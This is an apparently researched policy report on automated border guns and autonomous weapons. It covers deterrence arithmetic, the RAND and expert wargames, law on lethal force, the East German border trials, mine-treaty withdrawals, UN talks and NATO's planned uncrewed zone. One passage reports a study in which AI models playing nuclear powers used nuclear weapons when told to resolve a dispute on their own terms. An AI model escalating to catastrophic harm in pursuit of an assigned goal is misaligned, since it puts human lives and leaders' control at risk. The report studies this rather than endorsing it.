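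A commitment to fire automatically adds less to deterrence against an invasion, because soldiers usually shoot at an invading army anyway and the threat to defend one's own land is already fairly credible. It matters more for a small incursion that leaders might prefer to ignore. The enemy must also know about the gun and believe that its owner will not switch it off, but he cannot see a software setting, and the owner can reverse it quickly. Making fire easier to suspend weakens the commitment, so a border gun cannot provide the full benefit of both.

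A threat cannot deter someone who does not know he is crossing the line. A patrol may stray across a badly marked border, as North Korean soldiers may have done in 2026, and the gun may kill the soldiers before any leader knows about them. The patrol's side then has to decide whether the shooting was an accident, and its local commander may fire back before it decides. Strategists call the resulting escalation accidental if nobody intended the act that set it off, and inadvertent if somebody intended the act but not the escalation.

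Suppose automatic fire cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate invasion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but 1 in 100 killings of a stray patrol leads to an equally destructive war. With 20 stray patrols a year, the chance of at least one war starting this way is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the guns make war much more likely. At 4 stray patrols a year, the added risk roughly equals the reduction in invasion risk. Governments often tolerate deaths at a border without going to war, so 1 in 100 may be far too high. At 1 in 1,000, the two risks balance at about 40 patrols a year. These figures apply only if human guards would have killed none of the patrols and patrols keep coming after the first deaths.

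### Wargames

Researchers cannot start real crises to test how the weapon behaves in one, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people play governments or commanders. RAND, an American research organisation, used one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and every side had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that its central question was whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

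According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, Japan and the United States held a naval exercise in the game with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then used a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China's submarines sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and China later shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first human deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

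RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly attempts to calm a crisis. Crewed forces, it found, might deter better than uncrewed ones. Players used autonomy settings to show resolve, as Schelling's reasoning would predict, but China's lack of reaction to the naval exercise suggests that an opponent may ignore such a signal.

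The sequence of moves is weaker evidence about speed than RAND's conclusion implies. The Sasakawa article attributes much of the escalation to two factors other than speed: the Americans could not understand the AI's blockade, and China found it easy to attack unmanned machines. Japan and the United States deliberated before they sank the submarine, so a human decision caused the first deaths.

RAND's classification of who decides and who is exposed to danger applies more directly to a border. RAND judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines are exposed, because people have time to think and losing a machine gives less reason for revenge. It judged the combination of machines deciding and people being exposed the most dangerous. An automated gun facing human patrols across a border creates much the same combination. Its owner risks only a machine, but each mistake may kill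 soldiers and give their government a reason to retaliate.

RAND calls the study exploratory. It describes one game about ships and submarines with one set of players, and other players might have acted differently. Wargames may also exaggerate escalation because players tend to want to act, a bias that *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions as a common weakness of the method. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the related fear of "flash wars" but concludes that the balance of AI capability between states is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation their leaders perceive.

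*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger experiment, had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the American president during an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. Each team set rules for using a new AI weapon after learning whether its accuracy was high or low and whether its crew was well or poorly trained. Whatever the team advised, the scenario had the president use the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. China then either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo, and the teams chose a response.

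China's behaviour had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This gives reason to doubt that commanders would restrict a less accurate gun more tightly. However, each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also cannot show how likely an accident is to start a war, because every team experienced the misfire and played the side that had fired, whereas the crucial decision at a border would belong to the government whose soldiers had died.

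League and Dawson replaced the human players with AI models in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis in two versions of the game but used nuclear weapons in a third, where one side had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of the instructions from other causes. Their result concerns AI that advises or replaces leaders, whereas a sentry gun makes no such strategic choices. But it is a reason to check what goal a government has given any software that recommends when to switch the guns on.

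### Signs of trouble

A proposal may list many guns that all depend on the same command centre, power supply or communications link. If ten guns each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing in an attack, and the failures are independent, all ten will fail in one attack in 10 billion. But if none can fire without a shared link that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all ten will stop in one attack in 100. The number of guns is therefore a poor guide to how well the defence would withstand an attack. An assessor should ask for a list of everything the guns share, and for the results of a drill in which the army switches off each shared part in turn.

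People who did not build the system should help design that drill. A former adviser on tunnel warfare told N12 he had suggested having someone play Hamas and look for ways through the Gaza barrier, but he doubted anyone had done it. IAI's successful tests of its new system would be more convincing if an independent team had chosen the attacks.

The army also needs soldiers who can arrive before the attackers have finished crossing. The Gaza fence was supposed to delay attackers by 15 minutes, but according to Ynet's timeline, the first reinforcements arrived at 7.30, an hour after the attack began. One of the division's reserve battalions was away on exercise in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone* reports that the army had trained for single intrusions and had no troops left to send. A proposal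 should state how long the line would delay a large attack with half its guns out of action, and how long the reserve would take to arrive on a holiday weekend. If the reserve would take longer than the delay, the proposal cuts too many troops.

Finally, the army must be able to stop the guns quickly, even in confusion. At 8.29 on the morning of the Gaza attack, headquarters was receiving reports of only 55 per cent of the incidents under way. Commanders decided at 7.58 to seal the border from the air, but the order did not go out until 9.40. An order to stop firing could take as long. The assessor should ask who may give that order without consulting anyone, and how long the order takes to reach the last gun in a drill.

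The designers also have to decide what a gun does when it loses contact. If it stops firing, an attacker can disable it by cutting the link. If it keeps firing, it stays useful in an attack like the one from Gaza, but no leader can stop it after a mistake. Stopping is the safer setting on a border where the main danger is a war that neither government wants, but the army will need enough soldiers nearby to defend the border while the guns are disabled.

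## Checking whether the weapon is lawful

A shot that is lawful in war can be murder on the same border in peacetime, so an assessor has to establish which body of law applies before checking whether a weapon complies with it.

### Armed conflict or law enforcement

During an armed conflict, international humanitarian law regulates attacks. At other times soldiers and police must follow human rights law, which sets much stricter limits on killing. Which law applies depends on the facts, not on what a government calls the situation. Two states are in an armed conflict once one uses armed force against the other. A state is in an armed conflict with an armed group only if the fighting is sustained and the group is organised. The arrival of thousands of migrants is not an armed conflict, even if ministers call it an invasion.

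In an armed conflict, the rule of distinction allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths of enemy soldiers do not count in that comparison. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack when they learn it is a mistake.

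The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) permit law enforcement officers to shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, so a person's status as an enemy does not justify killing him. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), after a military policeman shot two unarmed conscripts who had absconded. It held that officers may not use lethal force against a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent crime, even if he will otherwise escape. On that reasoning, guards may not shoot someone merely to stop him crossing a border.

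The table applies both regimes to people who might cross the same stretch at night.

| Who crosses | Armed conflict | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier advancing with a rifle | Guards may shoot him without warning | Guards may shoot only if he is about to kill someone and nothing less would stop him |
| The same soldier walking home | Guards may still shoot him | Guards may not shoot him |
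| The same soldier with his hands up | Guards may not shoot him | Guards may not shoot him |
| Unarmed refugee | Guards may not target him | Guards may not shoot him |
| Smuggler carrying a rifle | Guards may not target him unless he joins the fighting | Guards may shoot only if he is about to kill someone and nothing less would stop him |

The software in an automated gun has a much harder task in peacetime than in war. It has to predict what a person is about to do and whether a warning, a fence or an arrest would stop him, whereas in war it mainly has to recognise who he is and whether he has surrendered or is wounded.

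Removing soldiers from the border also removes most of the lawful reasons to fire in peacetime. A crosser who enters a strip containing only machines cannot kill anyone there. He may smash the gun, but that would not endanger anyone's life. The possibility that he is on his way to attack a village would justify a shot only if he posed an imminent threat and nobody could stop him by other means. The UN commission on the Gaza protests regarded a threat as imminent only when it was seconds away. An uncrewed line is therefore easier to defend legally in war than in peacetime.

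Both regimes can apply on one border at once. When refugees flee across a front line, guards who are only controlling their entry must follow law enforcement rules. The Gaza protests took place during a long armed conflict, but the commission judged them civilian in nature and applied human rights law to the shootings.

The law that applies can also change within minutes. If two patrols exchange fire, an armed conflict may have begun before either government knows about it. An automated gun therefore needs a wartime and a peacetime setting, and an officer authorized to switch between them. If the officer leaves the wartime setting on after the fighting ends, the gun may shoot a soldier who is by then protected by law.

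A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of any new weapon they acquire. The assessor should ask for that review and check whether it covers peacetime use as well as an invasion, because the gun would be switched on mostly in peacetime.

### The leaders who ordered the mines

After German reunification, courts in Berlin tried some of the people responsible for deaths at East Germany's borders. Among them were Fritz Streletz, a former deputy defence minister; Heinz Keßler, a former defence minister; and Egon Krenz, who had briefly been head of state. All three went to prison and complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts in its judgment *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

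In 1993 a Berlin court sentenced Streletz to five and a half years and Keßler to seven and a half. It held Keßler responsible for seven deaths and Streletz for six. Mines had killed five of the seven victims, and guards had shot the other two. Klaus Seifert, aged 18, stepped on a landmine in 1971 and lost his left leg. He reached the West but died there after a series of operations. Fragmentation mines killed the other four mine victims between 1973 and 1984.

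Germany's Federal Court of Justice convicted both men of intentional homicide as "indirect principals", meaning people who commit a crime through others, although neither had laid a mine or fired a shot. They had sat on the National Defence Council, and the orders for guarding the border depended on its decisions. They knew that soldiers would obey those orders and that people had died as a result.

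In a separate trial, Krenz received six and a half years for four deaths, all shootings. He argued that by the time he joined the council in 1983, it had already decided to remove the mines and automatic-fire systems. His conviction is therefore not a precedent for automatic weapons, although accounts of the case often treat the three men alike.

The European court had to decide only whether punishing the three men broke Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The men said that East German law had allowed the killings, but the judges unanimously disagreed. East Germany's statutes let guards use firearms only against serious crimes and required them to preserve life where possible and give first aid to the wounded. The victims had been unarmed and had threatened nobody, so their attempts to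 leave were not serious crimes even under those statutes.

The court condemned the guards' orders and also the mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect". It found that the practice breached East Germany's constitution and international obligations.

A manufacturer could argue that a modern sentry gun is automatic but no longer indiscriminate. The judgment leaves some room for that argument, because the court named both properties and did not consider whether one would be enough. But the court also found that the deaths were "in no sense" the result of absolutely necessary force, because the fugitives' only aim was to leave. Like the mines, a gun that shot such fugitives would fail that test, even if it identified every one of them correctly.

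### The guard who fired himself

On the same day, the court decided the case of a guard who had himself opened fire. *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2001) describes how he and a colleague saw Manfred Weylandt swimming away from East Berlin one night in February 1972. They shouted, fired warning shots and then fired at him. One shot hit Weylandt in the head, and he drowned. The guards' superiors gave them a decoration and 150 marks each, and officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself.

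K.-H. W. was 20 at the time. A Berlin court convicted him of intentional homicide and gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. He argued that he had been the last link in a chain of command and had always obeyed orders. The European court took this seriously, because he had undergone indoctrination and risked an investigation if a fugitive escaped. It nevertheless upheld the conviction by 14 votes to 3. It held that even a private soldier could not show "total, blind obedience" to orders that so plainly violated the right to life.

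The Berlin court pointed out that K.-H. W. could have aimed into the water without fear of punishment, since nobody could have traced the bullets. Nobody can make that choice with a mine, because the soldier who lays it doesn't know whom it will hit and is usually elsewhere when it explodes. The courts could still hold people responsible for deaths from mines by following the orders up the chain of command. The law does not treat the person nearest the killing as the most responsible, since the leaders went to prison and the guard did not.

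Automation leaves fewer people at risk of prosecution, so fewer have a personal reason to refuse an unlawful order. The risk of prosecution was probably a weak restraint on K.-H. W., who was tried 21 years after the shooting, and only because his state had disappeared.

### Who answers for an automated gun

If a government sets an automated gun to shoot refugees, the law can treat the gun as a tool of whoever gave the order. Proving the order may be easier than it was in East Germany, where courts had to reconstruct the orders passed from the council to the guards. The gun's settings can record exactly what its owners set it to do, provided the army keeps the records and a later court can get them.

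Mistakes are harder to deal with. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, that autonomous weapons would leave victims without a remedy, because it would be unfair to punish an operator for a shot he could not foresee or prevent, and victims would struggle to sue the developers. The argument is strongest when everyone has acted carefully. If a well-tested gun mistakes a rake for a rifle, perhaps no individual has committed a crime. But prosecutors may be able to show recklessness or negligence if an officer ignored failed tests or left the gun on after a ceasefire.

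The state can still be responsible. The European court found a violation in the case of Erkan Erol, the Turkish boy who lost a leg in a minefield, although nobody had meant to hurt him. In *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar in the mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but held that poor planning and control of the operation had violated the right to life.

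Honest mistakes by human guards therefore often go unpunished too. A fair comparison would use the rate at which a state investigates and convicts its own guards, rather than assume that every wrongful shooting by a person leads to a trial. But a guard can at least explain in court what he saw and why he fired. To allow a comparable inquiry, the operators of an automated gun would have to preserve its sensor images, software version, settings and the name of the officer who approved them. A proposal that does not require these records would provide little accountability in practice.

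### How the Mine Ban Treaty separates tripwires from buttons

Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the legality of a mine at a border depends on whether a person decides to detonate it. The treaty bans mines designed to explode "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not ban mines that a soldier sets off by command, even if the explosive is identical. The usual example is the Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction. A party to the treaty may use a Claymore if an operator triggers it, but not if a tripwire does.

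The treaty would therefore ban the SM-70. Replacing its wires with a camera and recognition software would not make it lawful, since a person's presence would still set off the explosion. If the camera only alerted an operator who decided whether to detonate, the treaty would permit the device.

The difference can be small. In Spider, an American system, tripwires alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. The original design also had a "battlefield override" that would have let the tripwires set off the munitions directly, but the US Army later removed it. The United States has never joined the treaty, but a member state inspecting such a system would need to know whether the software had a similar mode that someone could switch on again.

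The mine ban probably does not cover an automated gun, even though the gun, like a mine, can kill without a person deciding to. The treaty defines a mine as a munition that explodes, and a gun stays in place and fires bullets. The negotiators wrote that definition for the devices that were killing civilians in the 1990s.

### Why five states left the treaty

Five states near Russia have withdrawn from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The treaty requires six months' notice and delays a withdrawal if the state is at war when the notice expires. These rules encouraged governments to leave before a crisis.

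The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025. They argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend the border. Russia does not belong to the treaty, so its army could use mines that theirs could not. The ministers also wanted to show that their countries would use every necessary measure in their defence. In its announcement, Estonia also said it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use such mines, which suggests that withdrawal was partly meant to show this resolve.

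Supporters point to Ukraine, where minefields have slowed attacks by both sides. This is evidence that mines can hinder an attack once a war has started, but it does not show that they would have deterred the invasion. Many of the mines there are also anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows, and treaty members can use command-detonated mines as well. By leaving, the five states therefore gained only anti-personnel mines that explode without a person deciding to detonate them. To justify leaving, they would have to show how much these mines add to their other defences, just as anyone proposing an automated gun should show how much it adds.

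Humanitarian organisations reply that such mines bring little military benefit and go on killing civilians, who make up most of the recorded casualties. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study of past wars commissioned by the Red Cross, found no case in which these mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. However, the Red Cross was already campaigning for a ban, and a mine could usefully delay an attack by a day without deciding a war. Still, the study examined the record, while the ministers' joint statement gave no estimate of attacks prevented. Norway, which also borders Russia, announced in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty.

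Critics also fear that if states can leave a treaty once a neighbour becomes dangerous, others will leave too. Supporters answer that a rule their likely enemy ignores protects few people. The two sides disagree about whether the extra mines would save a country from invasion, and about the value of a rule that states keep even when threatened.

The five states that left still belong to a protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that regulates mines. It generally requires armies to mark, fence and monitor minefields to keep civilians out, unless the mines destroy and deactivate themselves. The ordinary rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions also apply.

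### Proposals to ban automated fire at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would close the legal gap between mines and guns. According to Anews, it would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the rest. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, Red Cross official Cordula Droege says the aim is to limit autonomous weapons, not ban them all. The difference matters at a border, where an army may want to stop tanks or drones as well as people.

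| Weapon | Mine Ban Treaty | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mine that a person's movement sets off | Banned | Already supports a ban |
| Mine that an operator detonates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gun that fires at people by itself, supervised or not | Probably not covered | Banned |
| Gun that needs approval for each shot | Not covered | Allowed |
| Automated gun that fires only at vehicles | Not covered | Allowed within limits |

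The proposed ban would apply even to a very accurate gun facing only enemy soldiers, whom existing law allows an army to kill. It would therefore rule out the sentry Velez-Green argues for in Korea, however empty the zone was. The ban would not affect weapons with a remote operator or a real human in the loop. But it would give governments a reason to describe nominal approval as human control, so inspectors would need to check the operators' records.

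Human Rights Watch favours similar prohibitions. Its 2025 report is especially relevant to borders because it applies human rights law to policing as well as war. The report covers the rights to life and to a remedy. It also covers discrimination, because software may treat some groups as more threatening than others, and privacy, because developing and using such weapons may require surveillance of many people who have done nothing wrong. At a border, a sentry system would watch farmers and refugees every day, even if it never fired.

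Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) says that more than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also reports that 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it and 15 states abstained. These totals do not show how many states would sign a ban, because voting to discuss a weapon commits a government to much less than promising to give it up.

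States that oppose new rules argue that existing law is enough. Russia said at a meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how, and it claimed that the weapons could significantly reduce harm. Turkey, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, rejected any step towards a binding instrument and said that references to human control did not require constant direct control. On that reading, a government could argue that setting a gun's rules in advance was enough control.

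### What the UN talks have produced

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026. The chair told a meeting the following week that the group's agreed text requires "control and human judgment" so that the use of a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict. (The quoted wording comes from Turkey's statement, which quotes the text, because the automatic transcript garbles the phrase.) The text also contains measures on reducing risk and on responsibility.

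The text may not help someone facing a sentry gun at a peacetime border. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), changes sought by Russia, the United States and others narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law. An instrument built on this text could regulate a sentry gun during an invasion but not the same gun shooting a migrant a week earlier. Human rights law would still apply, but it has no specific rules for such weapons. The Red Cross's president raised this use in 2025, when she asked about the risks of autonomous weapons in law enforcement in ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*.

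The final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without traceability, a court may be unable to reconstruct why a gun fired or who chose its settings. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations.

Support for negotiations had meanwhile grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but decisions require consensus, so a single objection can block them.

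States at the November 2026 review conference agreed to the two-year mandate without committing to a binding treaty. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations at once. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms producers that opposed quick adoption of binding rules. By 2028 the expert group must also recommend whether its instrument should be binding.

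The previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to agree on negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) proposed an independent process like the ones that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, some observers and former military officials now say states should prepare for a route outside the consensus system. No single government could then block the text, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States, Israel and both Koreas never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and the five recent withdrawals show that members can leave when they feel threatened.

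The talks therefore change little for a gun that a government wants to install before 2028. The assessor has to apply existing law and can treat the draft as a sign of what a future rule might require. A contract signed now should allow for the possibility that the owner will later have to switch off automated fire at people.

### Arguments that figures can and cannot settle

The disputes over mines and autonomous weapons involve both predictions about deaths and principles that do not depend on those predictions. Supporters of mines predict that they will deter Russia, while critics predict that they will mainly kill civilians. Better evidence could change either view. Russia also predicts that autonomous weapons will reduce harm, but it gave no figures to support this in its September statement.

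Opponents of the weapons have little direct casualty evidence either. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drones caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. The figure includes casualties from semi-autonomous drones but does not separate them from casualties of strikes in which people chose the targets. It is good evidence that drones are harming civilians, but we can infer little from it about what automation adds to that harm.

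Human Rights Watch objects to automated killing on grounds of dignity, holding that a machine reduces people to data and cannot understand the value of the life it takes. If that makes automated killing wrong in itself, it remains wrong even when the gun kills fewer people than guards would. One objection is that a refugee dies just the same when a frightened soldier shoots him, and that people whom a better defence would save have dignity too. Defenders can reply that societies already reject some ways of killing without first asking whether those methods would save lives overall.

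The objection about accountability is partly a moral principle and partly a prediction about deaths. Some critics think that a person must answer for every killing, whatever the total. Others expect armies that escape responsibility to become careless and kill more people. Better records and stricter liability could reduce the second concern without satisfying the first. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability together, so a reader has to separate the risks that testing might reduce from the objections that it cannot answer.

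A reviewer can ask each side what result would change its mind. A supporter who says that deterrence saves lives should be able to say how many deaths would persuade him to remove the gun. A critic who would oppose the gun even if it killed nobody by mistake objects on principle, so a low error rate does not answer the objection.

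## Applying the assessment to NATO's planned uncrewed zone

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is a concept for meeting a Russian invasion with sensors, drones and robots before soldiers have to fight. Sam Rosenberg, the US Army planner who led its development, told Manea in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026) that the uncrewed zone would have three layers. In the detection layer, sensors on the ground and in the air find and track Russian forces. In the disruption layer, cheap, expendable attack drones break up the advance. In the destruction layer, artillery, missiles and long-range drones strike whatever is left.

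The sensors and drones would cover about 3,500 kilometres, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. EFDI also includes brigades of soldiers, stocks of munitions and a shared data network. A concept text published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, describes EFDI as a distributed system rather than a plan or a geographic line. A national parliament may therefore face separate purchases and rule changes without ever voting on the zone as a whole.

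### From a wargame to the first trials

The concept came from an American-led wargame in April 2025 that simulated a Russian invasion. About a month later General Christopher Donahue, who commanded both the US Army in Europe and NATO's land headquarters, asked his planners to add a deep defence using uncrewed systems. He presented the result that July as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line. In U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Transcript* (2025) he says his staff had already developed the capability to stop about 22 divisions. But a year later Rosenberg told Manea that industry could not yet build the systems in sufficient numbers or at an affordable price, or replace them quickly enough.

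Countries on the border were already building their own defences. In 2024 Poland launched East Shield, a programme of roughly 10 billion złoty for fortifications and surveillance facing Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed that year to build the Baltic Defence Line, which includes bunkers, anti-tank ditches and other obstacles. Ditches are not lethal by themselves, but all four countries could add anti-personnel mines now that they have left the Mine Ban Treaty.

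NATO and its members have since tried out parts of EFDI in at least six countries.

| Date | Place | What the participants tried |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Lithuania | German troops used uncrewed ground vehicles and counter-drone systems |
| December 2025 | Finland | Connections between systems |
| May 2026 | Latvia | A Latvian brigade used uncrewed ground vehicles in the exercise Crystal Arrow |
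| June 2026 | Slovakia | Drones, counter-drone systems, ground vehicles and communications |
| June 2026 | Germany | Several armies used the shared data network for the first time |
| November 2026 | Romania | American and Romanian specialists linked radars and interceptor drones to a command centre |

The first three entries come from C4ISRNET and the Slovak one from DVIDS's *NATO tests emerging capabilities on eastern flank* (2026). At the German event, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), engineers passed data from Lithuanian radars to equipment that Finnish platoon leaders would use. Mediafax's *Forțele Terestre Române și armata SUA consolidează apărarea aeriană pe flancul estic* describes the Romanian work in similar terms. These trials are good evidence that the equipment can be connected, but none of the published accounts gives an error rate or reports a test of whether the software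 can tell a soldier from a farmer.

NATO aims to have the whole concept in place by the end of 2027 if possible, according to *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026). The most recent target is narrower. EFDI was moving towards an initial capability against drones in 2027, according to a 4 December report, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026). The first phase would cover Finland, the Baltic states, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, according to myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*.

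Shooting down drones endangers far fewer people than shooting at whoever crosses a border, so a parliament could reasonably approve this phase on much less evidence. But the same network could later carry orders to weapons that kill people. The approval should therefore state which weapons may connect to the network.

### What officials say about who decides

Brigadier General Thomas Löwin, a senior operations officer at NATO's land headquarters, described the zone to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag in January 2026. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) quotes him as saying that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". A Romanian account of the same interview, Știrile ProTV's *NATO vrea „zone automatizate” de apărare, fără aproape niciun soldat*, reports instead that the decision would remain under human control. The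 difference may come only from translation, but it matters because a commander who switches on a hundred guns at dawn is responsible for everyone they kill that day, even though he controls none of the shots.

Major Ben Schiff, who manages the EFDI data network, says that people decide what a drone does but don't need to fly it. TechRadar takes this to mean that an operator has the final say on each strike. If that is right, the zone would have a human in the loop and would not use automated lethal force. Documents leaked to the German tabloid BILD also describe a commander choosing the weapon, according to The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*. But Schiff's words could also describe an officer who sends a drone to hunt for targets in a given area.

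NATO may not have settled whether to let autonomous sensors fire weapons. Brigadier Chris Gent, who oversees the integration of new technology at the land headquarters, told C4ISRNET that members differ on this and called the disagreement a hurdle. He has also said that NATO wants to shorten the flow of information so that it can make more use of AI and autonomy (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*).

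Neither Löwin nor Gent has said whether a person must approve each shot or may approve a whole area for several hours. They also have not said whether the rule for a tank would apply to a man on foot, or what an armed drone does when it loses its link. It is unclear which country's rule would apply when sensors in one country trigger weapons in another, as Gent wants. If Lithuania required approval for every shot and a neighbour did not, the neighbour could use Lithuanian radar data to kill someone without the approval that Lithuania's own forces would need. The members could solve this by applying the stricter country's rule to every shared target, but they would have to agree on it beforehand.

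### What the zone would add

A fair comparison starts with the defences NATO will have anyway. Germany plans to station about 4,800 soldiers in Lithuania by 2027, roughly 30 kilometres from Belarus, according to Euronews (2026). Other allied troops, the ditches, bunkers and artillery would also be there. Rosenberg says that EFDI supplements these forces rather than competing with them. An American army spokesman quoted by The Next Web also denies that it replaces soldiers.

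But Rosenberg also expects that some of the forces NATO had counted on may not be there in future. If governments treat the zone as a substitute for those forces, it could weaken the border as the Gaza fence did. The assessor should therefore compare the zone with existing plans twice, once with the promised brigades and once without them.

The more important alternative is the same zone with a person approving every shot at a human being. This version would still provide most of what planners want from EFDI. Sensors would give warning, drones would strike Russian vehicles, and NATO's soldiers would be out of reach in the first hours. Automated fire at people would add only the shots that must be taken before a person could approve them.

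That number might be large in an invasion. The concept text gives three to five minutes as the shortest time from detecting a target to striking it. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds to check a target. They could check 100 targets in five minutes, but 300 would take them 15 minutes. More operators would help, and so would letting software attack tanks by itself, leaving operators to check everyone who is on foot. Anyone proposing automated fire at people should explain why neither measure would be enough.

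### Whether it would deter Russia

NATO's planners worry most about a quick seizure of land. Rosenberg expects Russia would try to take a piece of allied territory before NATO could decide what to do, then threaten nuclear war to keep it. Russia assembled about 150,000 to 190,000 troops around Ukraine in 2022 under cover of exercises, and NATO could not quickly match that number. Rosenberg thinks Russia could pose such a threat within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending.

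NATO used to rely more on the threat of punishing Russia after an attack. Its garrisons in the east served partly as tripwire forces, troops who were too few to stop an invasion but whose deaths would bring the rest of the alliance into the war. Blanco (2026), writing for a US Army corps in *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, says such forces are no longer enough. EFDI is supposed to deter by denial instead. Machines would also take the first losses in place of the soldiers in those garrisons.

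This case is stronger than the one for the SM-70 mines or for guns on the Korean fence. Russia recently invaded a neighbour using the method the zone is designed to stop. The fighting in Ukraine also shows that drones can make movement extremely dangerous. A Latvian officer, Major Eduards Šinkūns, told reporters that no vehicle can move between the two armies without being destroyed.

But the drones in Ukraine have not persuaded Russia to stop attacking. Rosenberg himself says that Western planners often assume an army will give up after losing a certain share of its forces, while Russia may not view losses the same way. By his account, Russia was losing more than 1,000 soldiers a day in Ukraine.

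Losses alone would therefore have to come very fast to make an invasion fail. In an invented example, 150,000 Russian soldiers attack 50,000 defenders, an advantage of three to one. To halve that advantage, the zone would have to put 75,000 of the attackers out of action. At 1,000 a day this would take 75 days, and Russia would have seized what it wanted long before then. Doing it in five days would require 15,000 a day. The zone could also succeed by destroying bridging equipment and fuel trucks, which an army cannot advance without, however little its commanders care about casualties. An assessor should ask the planners how far they expect an attack to get in its first three days, which cannot be inferred from the number of Russians killed.

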